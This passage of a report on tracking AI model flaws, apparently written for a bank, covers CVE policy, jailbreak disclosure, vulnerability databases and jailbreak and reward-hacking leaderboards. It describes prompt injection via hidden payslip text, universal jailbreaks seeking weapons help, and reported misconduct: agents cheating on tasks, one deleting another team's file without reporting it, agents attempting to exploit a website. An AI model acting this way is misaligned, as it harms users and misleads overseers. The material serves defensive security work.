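About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Supply-chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of all records. Adversarial AI made up 0.52%, or fewer than 700 records in about five years. Disclosures with adversarial implications have increased since 2024, but some of NIST's attack types remain under-represented. Maugeri recommends making records more detailed and including the full text of advisories in future analyses.

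Other counts are much higher. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites the security company Trend Micro, which counted more than 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, or 4.42% of that year's total. That is roughly Maugeri's total for the whole period. The two must define "AI-related" differently, since Trend Micro also counted about 1,600 in the previous year, so growth cannot explain the difference. A broad definition could include any bug in a product that contains AI.

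The split between Maugeri's groups matters more to an operator than the total number of records. About two-thirds of the AI records describe conventional software problems, which an ordinary scanner can match by library and version. Records in the adversarial group may also name an application, rather than the model, as the affected product, so searching for a pinned model's name could easily return nothing.

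### Should models have CVE identifiers?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE to a model is usually a mistake. According to NVIDIA, most proposed model CVEs describe a bug in the surrounding software, tampering with weights or data on their way to the user, or normal statistical behaviour such as bias and memorisation. NVIDIA would assign CVEs for software bugs to the affected software, handle tampering through supply-chain checks, and address statistical behaviour through the design of the application.

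NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database by sending crafted queries through a careless application. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application. NVIDIA treats model theft the same way, because an attacker who reconstructs a model from its answers is exploiting unlimited queries or overly detailed outputs. Deliberate poisoning is a possible exception. A CVE may be useful when an attacker plants a backdoor during training, because this produces a particular weights file that others can identify and avoid.

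The comparison with SQL injection is limited because an LLM cannot reliably keep commands separate from data, which is how developers prevent SQL injection. Fixing a flaw in the application is therefore less likely to work for an LLM than for a database.

OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction in its CVE assignment policy of 20 November 2025. The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour or content, which OpenAI wants people to report through separate channels. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix, but generally not to problems on its own servers. An operator that pins a hosted GPT model should therefore not expect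 a CVE when somebody finds a jailbreak for it.

OpenAI has stated a position. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

The CVE rules themselves are more open to covering models. They forbid numbering authorities from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses AI. If the decision is unclear, the authority should lean towards assigning one, so that people can at least discuss the problem. If a supplier has announced in advance that it will not assign a CVE to a publicly disclosed vulnerability, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another authority to assign the identifier.

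Other rules favour NVIDIA and OpenAI. Under one of them, getting past a detector should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern, and many jailbreaks do little more than get past a detector. According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security*, the CVE Program's AI working group concluded early on that a prompt injection that only evades detection would generally not qualify, while one that exposes personal data or hidden functions could. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

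Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that the CVE Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. This does not change how anyone records flaws in the models themselves.

### The case for identifiers

Spring and colleagues explored the opposite position in two thought experiments, assigning CVEs first to machine-learning algorithms and then to trained models. Their example of an algorithm was gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights during training. Attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. Spring and colleagues concluded that, under the 2020 CVE rules, the problem seemed to qualify for a single identifier covering every system that uses the method. Several of them and their colleagues still thought it belonged in a catalogue of general weaknesses,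 partly because gradient descent has no owner who could be responsible for fixing it.

A trained model is a better candidate, because it has a defined version and people may use it for years. Spring and colleagues imagined a CVE for a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used object detectors. A building's security team could read the entry and check whether its cameras use either detector. The team could then require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt.

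The example also shows how difficult it would be to decide which versions of a detector share an identifier. One of the detectors appeared first in MATLAB and then in Python, and other people rebuilt it in several more programming frameworks. Spring and colleagues also noted that, as of 2020, attackers could defeat any trained model whose defences they knew, so every release would have open CVEs. Many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities by a deadline, which would be impossible if no fix existed. Researchers might also stop sharing models if they saw a CVE as a mark against their work.

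In their view, identifiers would still give researchers and security teams a common reference. Even without a fix, owners might learn that more of their systems were vulnerable than they had realised, and reconsider whether they needed those systems or had protected them well enough.

Fazelnia and colleagues instead propose a separate database for AI, with its own "AI-CVE" identifiers. Each entry would have 15 fields, including the model's type and version, the affected products, the root cause and the mitigation. Their sample entry describes an attack that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data. The entry gives useful advice, such as returning only the most likely answers and rounding the model's confidence scores. But it covers Google's and Amazon's services together and gives the version as "2017", so an operator could not match it to a pinned version. Fazelnia and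 colleagues acknowledge that linking vulnerabilities to specific products may need more research.

### What an identifier would tell an operator

An identifier is useful to an operator if it specifies particular versions and leads to some action. The table shows how these two criteria apply to different kinds of flaws.

| Flaw | Specific to a version? | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution when Keras loads a file (CVE-2025-1550) | Yes, certain versions of the library | Update the library |
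| Flaw in Apple's Face ID (CVE-2019-8760) | Yes, Face ID before the fix | Install Apple's update |
| Backdoor planted in a weights file | Yes, the file and its copies | Stop using the file |
| T-shirt that hides its wearer from two detectors | Partly, because nobody has a full list of copies | Add another kind of sensor |
| Jailbreak that works on several models | Partly, if testers list the versions they tried | Add a filter or ask the provider for one |
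| Prompt injection in general | No | Limit what the application can do |
| Country bias in the sentiment model | Yes, the weights and their copies | Hide country names or replace the model |

NVIDIA's position is convincing for prompt injection in general. A CVE that applied to nearly every LLM would appear in every scan without helping anyone choose between versions. A general warning in a catalogue of weaknesses would be more useful to operators.

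The Face ID entry is harder for NVIDIA to explain. Spring and colleagues point out that Apple fixed the problem by improving Face ID's machine-learning models. Apple has not published the details, but a CVE can apparently describe a flaw in a model and direct users to a corrected version. Apple could supply that version because it controlled the whole product.

Jailbreaks are the hardest flaws to match to a version. NVIDIA asks whether a problem is unique to one model, but an operator needs to know whether it affects their version, even if it affects others too. If testers find that a jailbreak works on four versions and fails on six others, a record of all ten results would help anyone who runs one of those versions. CVE records can already list several products and mark each as affected, unaffected or unknown. The results might not last, because providers change their safeguards, so the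 record would need the date and host of each test.

OpenAI's exclusion matters little to operators when OpenAI blocks a jailbreak on its own servers, because they have nothing to install. It matters more when the jailbreak keeps working, since they may want to add their own filter or withdraw a feature. The CVE rules recommend disclosing a vulnerability and assigning it an identifier when someone other than the supplier must act or assess the risk. An unfixed jailbreak qualifies if the numbering authority accepts it as a vulnerability.

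The country bias meets both practical tests more clearly than most jailbreaks do, because it belongs to identifiable weights and the operator has obvious ways to respond. But even a perfect CVE scanner would miss it, because the CVE system does not usually cover bias. To learn of such flaws, an operator also has to match its inventory against other sources.

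## Where are flaws in AI models reported, and how much reaches operators?

People who find flaws in AI models mostly report them to the companies that make the models, and those companies publish little of what they receive. Public databases list some of the flaws that companies don't publish, but many entries omit the model's version. An operator therefore has to follow several sources, and should also ask its supplier to notify it directly of flaws.

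### From the finder to the bank

Suppose a security researcher finds that hidden text in a payslip can make claude-sonnet-4-6 put a false statement in a letter. The researcher has probably never heard of the bank's loan letters and will tell Anthropic, which has the best chance of fixing the problem.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual practice in software security. The finder reports a flaw privately, gives the supplier time to fix it, and then publishes. The delay keeps attackers from learning a working method while customers are still exposed. If several suppliers' products share the flaw, a coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988.

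CERT/CC now also handles AI flaws. Its experts review incoming reports with Carnegie Mellon University's AI security response team, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a vulnerability note. The bank could first learn of the payslip flaw from that note.

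The supplier of installed software has to tell customers about a flaw so that they will install the fix, but Anthropic hosts its model and could block the hidden text on its own servers without telling customers. Cattell and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a problem in a hosted model once the provider has fixed it. Unless Anthropic announced the fix, the bank would not know that some of the letters it had already sent might be wrong.

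A scan for CVE identifiers would also miss some vulnerability notes. Cattell and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which CERT/CC published a note on a way to evade Cylance's AI malware detector, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

Reports of bias are harder to handle than reports of security flaws. According to Cattell and colleagues, a report may rest on a skewed sample, and a supplier can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check. They proposed an independent panel to settle such disputes. Organisers tried this at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference. Participants received a description of the model's intended use and submitted statistical evidence, and a panel mediated disagreements.

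### What AI companies agree to hear about

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, using data up to August 2025. The researchers could find no reporting channel for 36% of the vendors, not even a security email address. Another 40% paid for valid reports through bug bounty programmes, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address.

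The study counted 115 vendors that had a reporting channel but whose policies did not say whether they wanted reports about AI, and seven that refused such reports outright. Vendors that did not mention AI would not necessarily refuse these reports. For example, the policy of Cursor, the AI coding tool, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, yet the company had fixed prompt injection flaws in its agent.

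The policies that did mention AI included some types of flaw much more often than others. The table shows how often they put each type in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

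Vendors nearly always accepted reports of threats to their data or intellectual property, but often excluded problems with what a model writes. Only 5% accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content and misinformation, which made up 41% of the public incidents that the researchers linked to these vendors. The disparities in the loan letters would therefore fall outside most vendors' reporting programmes.

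Operators that buy a finished application face a further difficulty, because a flaw in the application may come from another company's model. Among model providers, 48% addressed AI in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. The study recommends that application vendors forward relevant reports to the model provider, or name the AI services they depend on so that researchers can report to the right company.

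These percentages may have changed since. At least 20 vendors changed the AI provisions in their policies in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

### Secrecy about jailbreaks

Jailbreaks have caused the sharpest dispute over disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who find and report jailbreaks themselves, wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers.

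OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be admitted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and accept the company's own grading of severity, against criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

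A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may report it to only one of them, because the NDAs do not clearly allow researchers to tell the others. Researchers outside the programmes can have even less success. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

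Some delay is reasonable, because if a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the provider has blocked it, anyone can use it to get dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs. But they want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms once the provider has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed.

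Companies also explain why they exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, that complete prevention may be impossible, and that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI says model safety problems are not separate faults that it can fix directly. Other vendors in the 264-vendor study describe jailbroken outputs as expected behaviour or say they cannot reproduce them consistently.

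Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's point about long-term effort, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also suspect companies want to protect their reputations and avoid creating records that could help someone sue them. Those motives are plausible but hard to prove.

The NDAs cover even resolved jailbreaks, which is harder to defend than a temporary delay in disclosure. A provider could argue that a method it has blocked may still work on another company's model, or on open-weight models that nobody can update remotely. That would justify withholding the exact prompt, but not barring a researcher from saying that the problem had existed.

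Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5. It requires no NDA but offers no payment. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model days after its launch because of its cyber capabilities.

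None of these arrangements gives operators a right to hear about a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for sharing such information, but only among member companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The NDAs restrict researchers, so a provider could presumably still warn its customers. Operators of an open-weight model have to add any new safeguard themselves, so delaying publication protects them only if somebody tells them about the jailbreak in the meantime. The developer rarely knows who all these operators are, and warning everyone who might have downloaded the model would amount to publishing the jailbreak.

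### What the public sources hold

No single public source covers both security flaws and ethical problems well, and their counts measure different things.

| Source | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | About 40 older vulnerability entries, and 2026 reports numbered up to 709 by 17 March | Most versions of most models |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms, with incident numbers up to 1828 by mid-November 2026 | Flaws that have not yet caused trouble, and usually the version |
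| OECD incident monitor | About 19,565 incidents and hazards from news stories by 2 December 2026 | Technical details, and anything the press has not covered |
| MITRE ATLAS | Methods of attacking AI systems, with case studies | Accidental failures, and a list of affected versions |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws that researchers submit for payment | Findings that it has not yet made public |
| Provider advisories | Changes and fixes that the provider chooses to announce | Many flaws fixed on the provider's servers |

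AVID has changed the most. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. AVID defines a vulnerability as a failure that recurs and a report as a record of one occurrence, with evidence. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar then announced a rebuilt database with 277 new reports, and hundreds more followed. AVID has paused adding vulnerability entries because people in the field do not yet agree on what an AI vulnerability is.

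AVID's coverage is narrower than its number of reports suggests. Its list includes 88 reports from running one automated scanner, Garak, against one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with each report covering a single test. More than 30 others reproduce CVE records for OpenClaw, an AI agent program. The list would give an operator of Kimi-K2 a lot of useful material but might have none for an operator of another model.

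AVID describes its reports as reproducible down to specific models and datasets, but some report titles identify the model more precisely than others. The titles of a group of 2025 evaluations include the snapshot name gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which an operator could match directly to its inventory. Dozens of the 2026 jailbreak titles give only "Multiple Model" instead of a model name, so an operator has to open each report to see which models the testers tried.

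Many of those jailbreaks probably came from 0DIN, since Majumdar lists its scans among AVID's sources. 0DIN pays researchers for AI flaws and coordinates disclosure with the affected companies. AVID also imports CVE records, so adding the databases' totals together would count some flaws more than once.

The AI Incident Database records events, mostly from news reports. Krawczyk and colleagues report that it held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, in March 2026. It has been growing quickly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July, and the numbering had advanced by another 210 by mid-November. The database's standard fields include the date, the deploying organisation, the people harmed and the system involved, but not the system's exact version. Anyone can sign up for notices of new incidents.

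An entry may give an operator little information. In Incident 1828, AI agents attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during safety tests by the firm Trajectory Labs. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones they were. Trajectory Labs had identified them as publicly available frontier models, so many companies may have been using them, but none could tell from the entry whether its own model was involved.

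The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*). AIM is much larger because software gathers and labels its entries from news stories. It tags each event by industry and type of harm, which would help the bank find stories about finance. But its hazards for 2 December 2026 include a Swiss regulator's general warning about AI-driven cyberattacks and Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, neither of which would help the bank assess its model. An entry from the day before, on New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual images of children generated by the chatbot Grok, would matter to any company using Grok.

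MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, designed ATLAS for studying attackers. ATLAS describes their techniques, such as poisoning a model's training data or altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. The bank could use ATLAS to decide what to test for, but would need another source to learn whether an attack works on claude-sonnet-4-6.

### Can one report reach everyone?

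Researchers who want to report a flaw to several of these organisations usually have to fill in several forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before building FLARE-AI, a shared reporting tool. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations.

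Most of the forms had a field for the model's name but not for its version, so any further detail had to go in free text. Developers told the researchers that they also needed the version, the way the person had reached the model (a website, an API or another company's product) and the location. The person who finds a flaw usually knows these details at the time, but if the form has no fields for them, an operator reading a later database entry may be unable to recover them.

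FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the person answers yes to the last question, FLARE-AI stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and the longest route has about 30.

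The tool then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each item so that other software can interpret it. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests that model's developer and suitable coordinators and databases as recipients. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the report by email or through a direct connection between computer systems. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, and a reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone.

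One of these connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. This could help the bank indirectly. If the researcher with the payslip sent a report through FLARE-AI, CERT/CC could check whether other companies' models had the same weakness and publish a note covering all of them. But FLARE-AI sends reports to developers, coordinators, government agencies, hosting sites and databases, and has no list of the operators that use each model.

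FLARE-AI does have a version field, but it does not guarantee a precise match. In the paper's sample report, the field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", without a date. The report describes an attack that reconstructs part of a model's weights from its answers. According to the description, the attacker recovered entire matrices from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. An operator that searched only the version field for either of those models would miss the report.

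Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. In early trials, security researchers used it to report real flaws they had found earlier, and pointed out confusing terms and missing answer options, which the developers corrected. This suggests the form became easier to use. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on the number of reports, the speed of sorting them and the quality of coordination to future research. They have also not yet extended it to flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the tool but note that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage with it.

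### What to ask of a supplier

The supplier often knows about a flaw before it is reported publicly, so a contract can give an operator earlier and more precise information. FINOS wants contracts to require security advisories, but these would leave out most ethical problems, and FINOS sets no deadline for issuing them. The table lists fuller suggested terms for the bank, with time limits that are only examples.

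| Term | What the bank could ask for |
|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Security vulnerabilities, jailbreaks, and evidence of bias or other harmful behaviour |
| Versions | Every affected identifier, including older versions still in service, and those the supplier has not tested |
| Content | What can go wrong, under what conditions, and what the bank should do |
| Fixes | The date of any change to safeguards, even if the bank has nothing to install |
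| Contact | A named person and a deputy on each side, with an address that staff monitor |
| Urgent notice | Two working days after the supplier confirms a serious flaw or learns that attackers are using it |
| Other notice | Thirty days after confirmation, or 90 days after a credible report that the supplier has not resolved |
| The bank's own reports | An acknowledgement within two working days and an assessment within ten |

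Starting the clock when the supplier confirms a flaw is reasonable, because some reports are wrong and the bank would not want to investigate them all. But a supplier could then postpone notice by never finishing its assessment. The 90-day limit prevents this, and is similar to the few months that software researchers have traditionally waited before publishing a flaw.

A notice could warn customers that hidden text in uploaded documents can alter the output of claude-sonnet-4-6, and advise them to remove such text before the model reads the document. The bank could act on this without the working prompt, and the notice would give attackers little help. The bank would have to keep the notice confidential until publication, but it should reserve the right to inform its regulator and to report flaws it finds itself to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The law will require some notices in any case.

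The date of a fix is worth asking for because it would let the bank use its logs to review the letters written while the flaw was open. Without it, staff might test the current system, find nothing wrong and conclude that no customer ever received a false statement.

Some suppliers already promise researchers similar deadlines, though they may object to promising them to customers. In the 264-vendor study, 65% of the policies that mentioned AI committed to a timetable for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that didn't mention it. A large bank may be able to negotiate a similar commitment. A small company that has to accept standard terms can still ask these questions before buying and compare suppliers' answers.

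If the bank buys its letter-writing system from an application vendor, the contract should require the vendor to pass on notices from the model's provider and to state exactly which model version the system uses. An operator that downloads open-weight files usually has no supplier to make these commitments. It could pay a hosting or support company to watch for flaws, or assign an employee to follow the model's repository and the public databases.

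## What do published research and safety tests reveal about one version?

Published research can show how a version behaves under attack or on a sensitive task, but each result holds only for the version and settings that the researchers tested, at the time of the test. Most of this work concerns new and well-known models, so an operator of an older version has to search more widely and draw conclusions more carefully.

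### Running a research watch

A research watch is a regular search for new findings about the models an operator runs. Researchers often write a model's name differently from its exact identifier, so the bank would search for both "claude-sonnet-4-6" and "Claude Sonnet 4.6". It would also search for the family name, "Claude", because a flaw in a closely related model may affect its own. That search returns far too many results unless the bank adds a word such as "bias" or "jailbreak". An operator of a fine-tuned model also needs to search for the base model's name. One that runs its own models should also search for the serving software, such as vLLM, which loads the weights and answers requests.

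The bank should also search for its task. Researchers who compare five models may name them only in the methods section, so a search of titles and abstracts for "Claude" could miss the study. A search for "LLM explanations" with "credit" would have been more likely to find the paper on loan letters.

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a public archive, often months before a journal or conference publishes them. The bank should also follow outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and security conferences such as Black Hat and USENIX Security. Developers report their own safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. These are worth reading even if an operator does not plan to upgrade, because developers often include the previous version's results for comparison.

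A system card may describe tests on a model slightly different from the one on sale. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK institute received "an early snapshot" to test. Outside testers shared their initial findings with Anthropic, which compared them with its own results for the snapshots and the final versions. Readers should check whether a published figure refers to a snapshot or a final version.

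A weekly search would probably suit the bank, with an extra one whenever Anthropic releases a model or there is a large security conference. A company whose chatbot is open to the public might search daily, because anyone can try a new jailbreak on it. One named person should do the reading, with a deputy for holidays, or each team will assume that another is doing it. That person needs to know how the bank uses its model at least as well as they know AI research, since a paper's relevance usually depends on the task.

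The reader should log every item they considered, including the ones they rejected. An entry in the bank's log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, by Priest, November 2026 |
| Found | 23 November 2026, weekly search for "LLM" with "bank complaints" |
| Reader | Ana Silva, model risk team |
| Versions tested | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a system that returns probabilities |
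| Version we run | claude-sonnet-4-6, for loan refusal letters |
| Decision | Not relevant to the letters |
| Reason | Different models and a different task: they chose a remedy for a complaint, while ours explains a decision that another system has made |
| Reopen if | We use any LLM to sort, assess or settle complaints |
| Passed on | Two wordings of one complaint sometimes got different decisions. Suggested to the test team as a check on our letters |

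The "Reopen if" line matters most. If the bank decides a year later to use an LLM for complaints, whoever plans the project can search the log and find the paper. The reason for setting a paper aside should also be specific. "Different task" is often a good reason, but "different version" is a poor one by itself because related models share many flaws.

### Three public trackers

Public trackers save an operator some searching because they run the same tests on many models and publish the results for each model by name. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker reports on 78 models and has 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but not every model has been tested on every benchmark. The two benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models each, and the one on cheating covers 20.

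For the weapons benchmarks, testers use jailbreaks to try to get dangerous help from a model and record the chance that one attempt succeeds. The cheating benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table gives scores for three models released in November, and lower scores are better.

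| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Other models cheated far more often. Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and collects new attacks through public contests. In the most recent contest, from 16 to 27 November, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

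FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer models and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. The researchers combined widely known jailbreak methods into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They used these to request help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They tried attacks on a few requests first, then tested those that did well on a larger set. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it ultimately succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five areas.

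| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The random search therefore greatly understates what a skilled attacker could do. For the two models where no universal jailbreak was found, the cost is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend to find one, if one exists.

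The researchers also tested three earlier versions, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In biology, the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced a similar or greater number for Grok 4.5, and the random attacks also found more for Grok 4.5 overall. An operator that moved from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 would have gained protection in biology and possibly lost some in other areas.

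The third tracker is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public tests, and the fifth is the firm's own and applies common jailbreak techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

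Artificial Analysis limited this first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. The bank therefore cannot use the index to decide whether its model treats applicants fairly.

### How to read a published result

If a company runs Grok 4.5 behind a public chatbot and reads that finding a universal jailbreak costs $58, it should compare the test with its own system before acting on that figure.

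Timm and colleagues identify each model by its product name and the week of testing (the week of 13 July 2026 for Grok 4.5). They also give the reasoning level, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. They ran Grok 4.5 at "high", its top level, and note that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher levels. If the company uses a lower level to save money, its chatbot may be easier to jailbreak than the model they tested.

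The researchers sent their attacks through each provider's own service, with the provider's safeguards in place. A filter the company has added might block some of the attacks, and a different host might lack some of the provider's protections. The tests also used plain text conversations in which the model had no tools, so they give little information about an agent that can open files or send emails.

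The date of a test matters too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publishing, so some of the July jailbreaks may no longer work. An old test that found no problem can also become unreliable as attackers develop new methods.

The number of attempts can change a score a great deal. Arena, which usually ranks models by users' votes and is separate from Gray Swan's contests, sent 735 dangerous requests to each of 15 open-weight models five times. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, but it complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, the model would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests. The real figure is lower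 because the model complies more often with some requests than with others. An operator cannot reliably calculate one rate from the other, so it should compare only scores that allow the same number of attempts.

Scoring also introduces errors. Timm and colleagues had an AI system judge the responses and compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 of them. The system counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The misses matter because a jailbreak has to score at least 75% to count as universal. If the system missed 23.6% of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count. In biology, where the system missed 33%, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would fall below the threshold. Some biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did pass, so the miss rate cannot have been the same for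 every jailbreak, but the published counts are probably too low.

The researchers also did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. They judged whether an answer was specific and addressed the request, so some of the answers they counted as successes may have contained instructions that would not work.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing models, but an attacker without the software would face different costs. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against the strongest safeguards, so finding no universal jailbreaks is only modest reassurance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that one team of specialists had a 100% success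 rate across the frontier models it tested.

Readers should also check who paid for a test and who else pays the tester. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private evaluations to AI developers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI also sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest. These ties have not obviously protected any developer. A Google model has the worst cheating score, and an Nvidia model did very badly on prompt injection even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks.

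FAR.AI also has ties to companies whose models it tests. In 2025 it found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Those two companies' models did best on its leaderboard a year later. The simplest explanation is that their safeguards improved, but the companies may also have become especially good at stopping the kinds of attack FAR.AI uses. A result from a tester with different methods would therefore add useful evidence.

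### Why rankings disagree

Grok 4.7 has one of the worst cheating scores on Gray Swan's tracker, but F5 Labs, a security vendor, places Grok 4.7 High third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Both results could be right, because F5 Labs ranks models on security, while the cheating test gives agents ordinary work with no attacker. Models can also rank differently on different tests within one tracker. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less.

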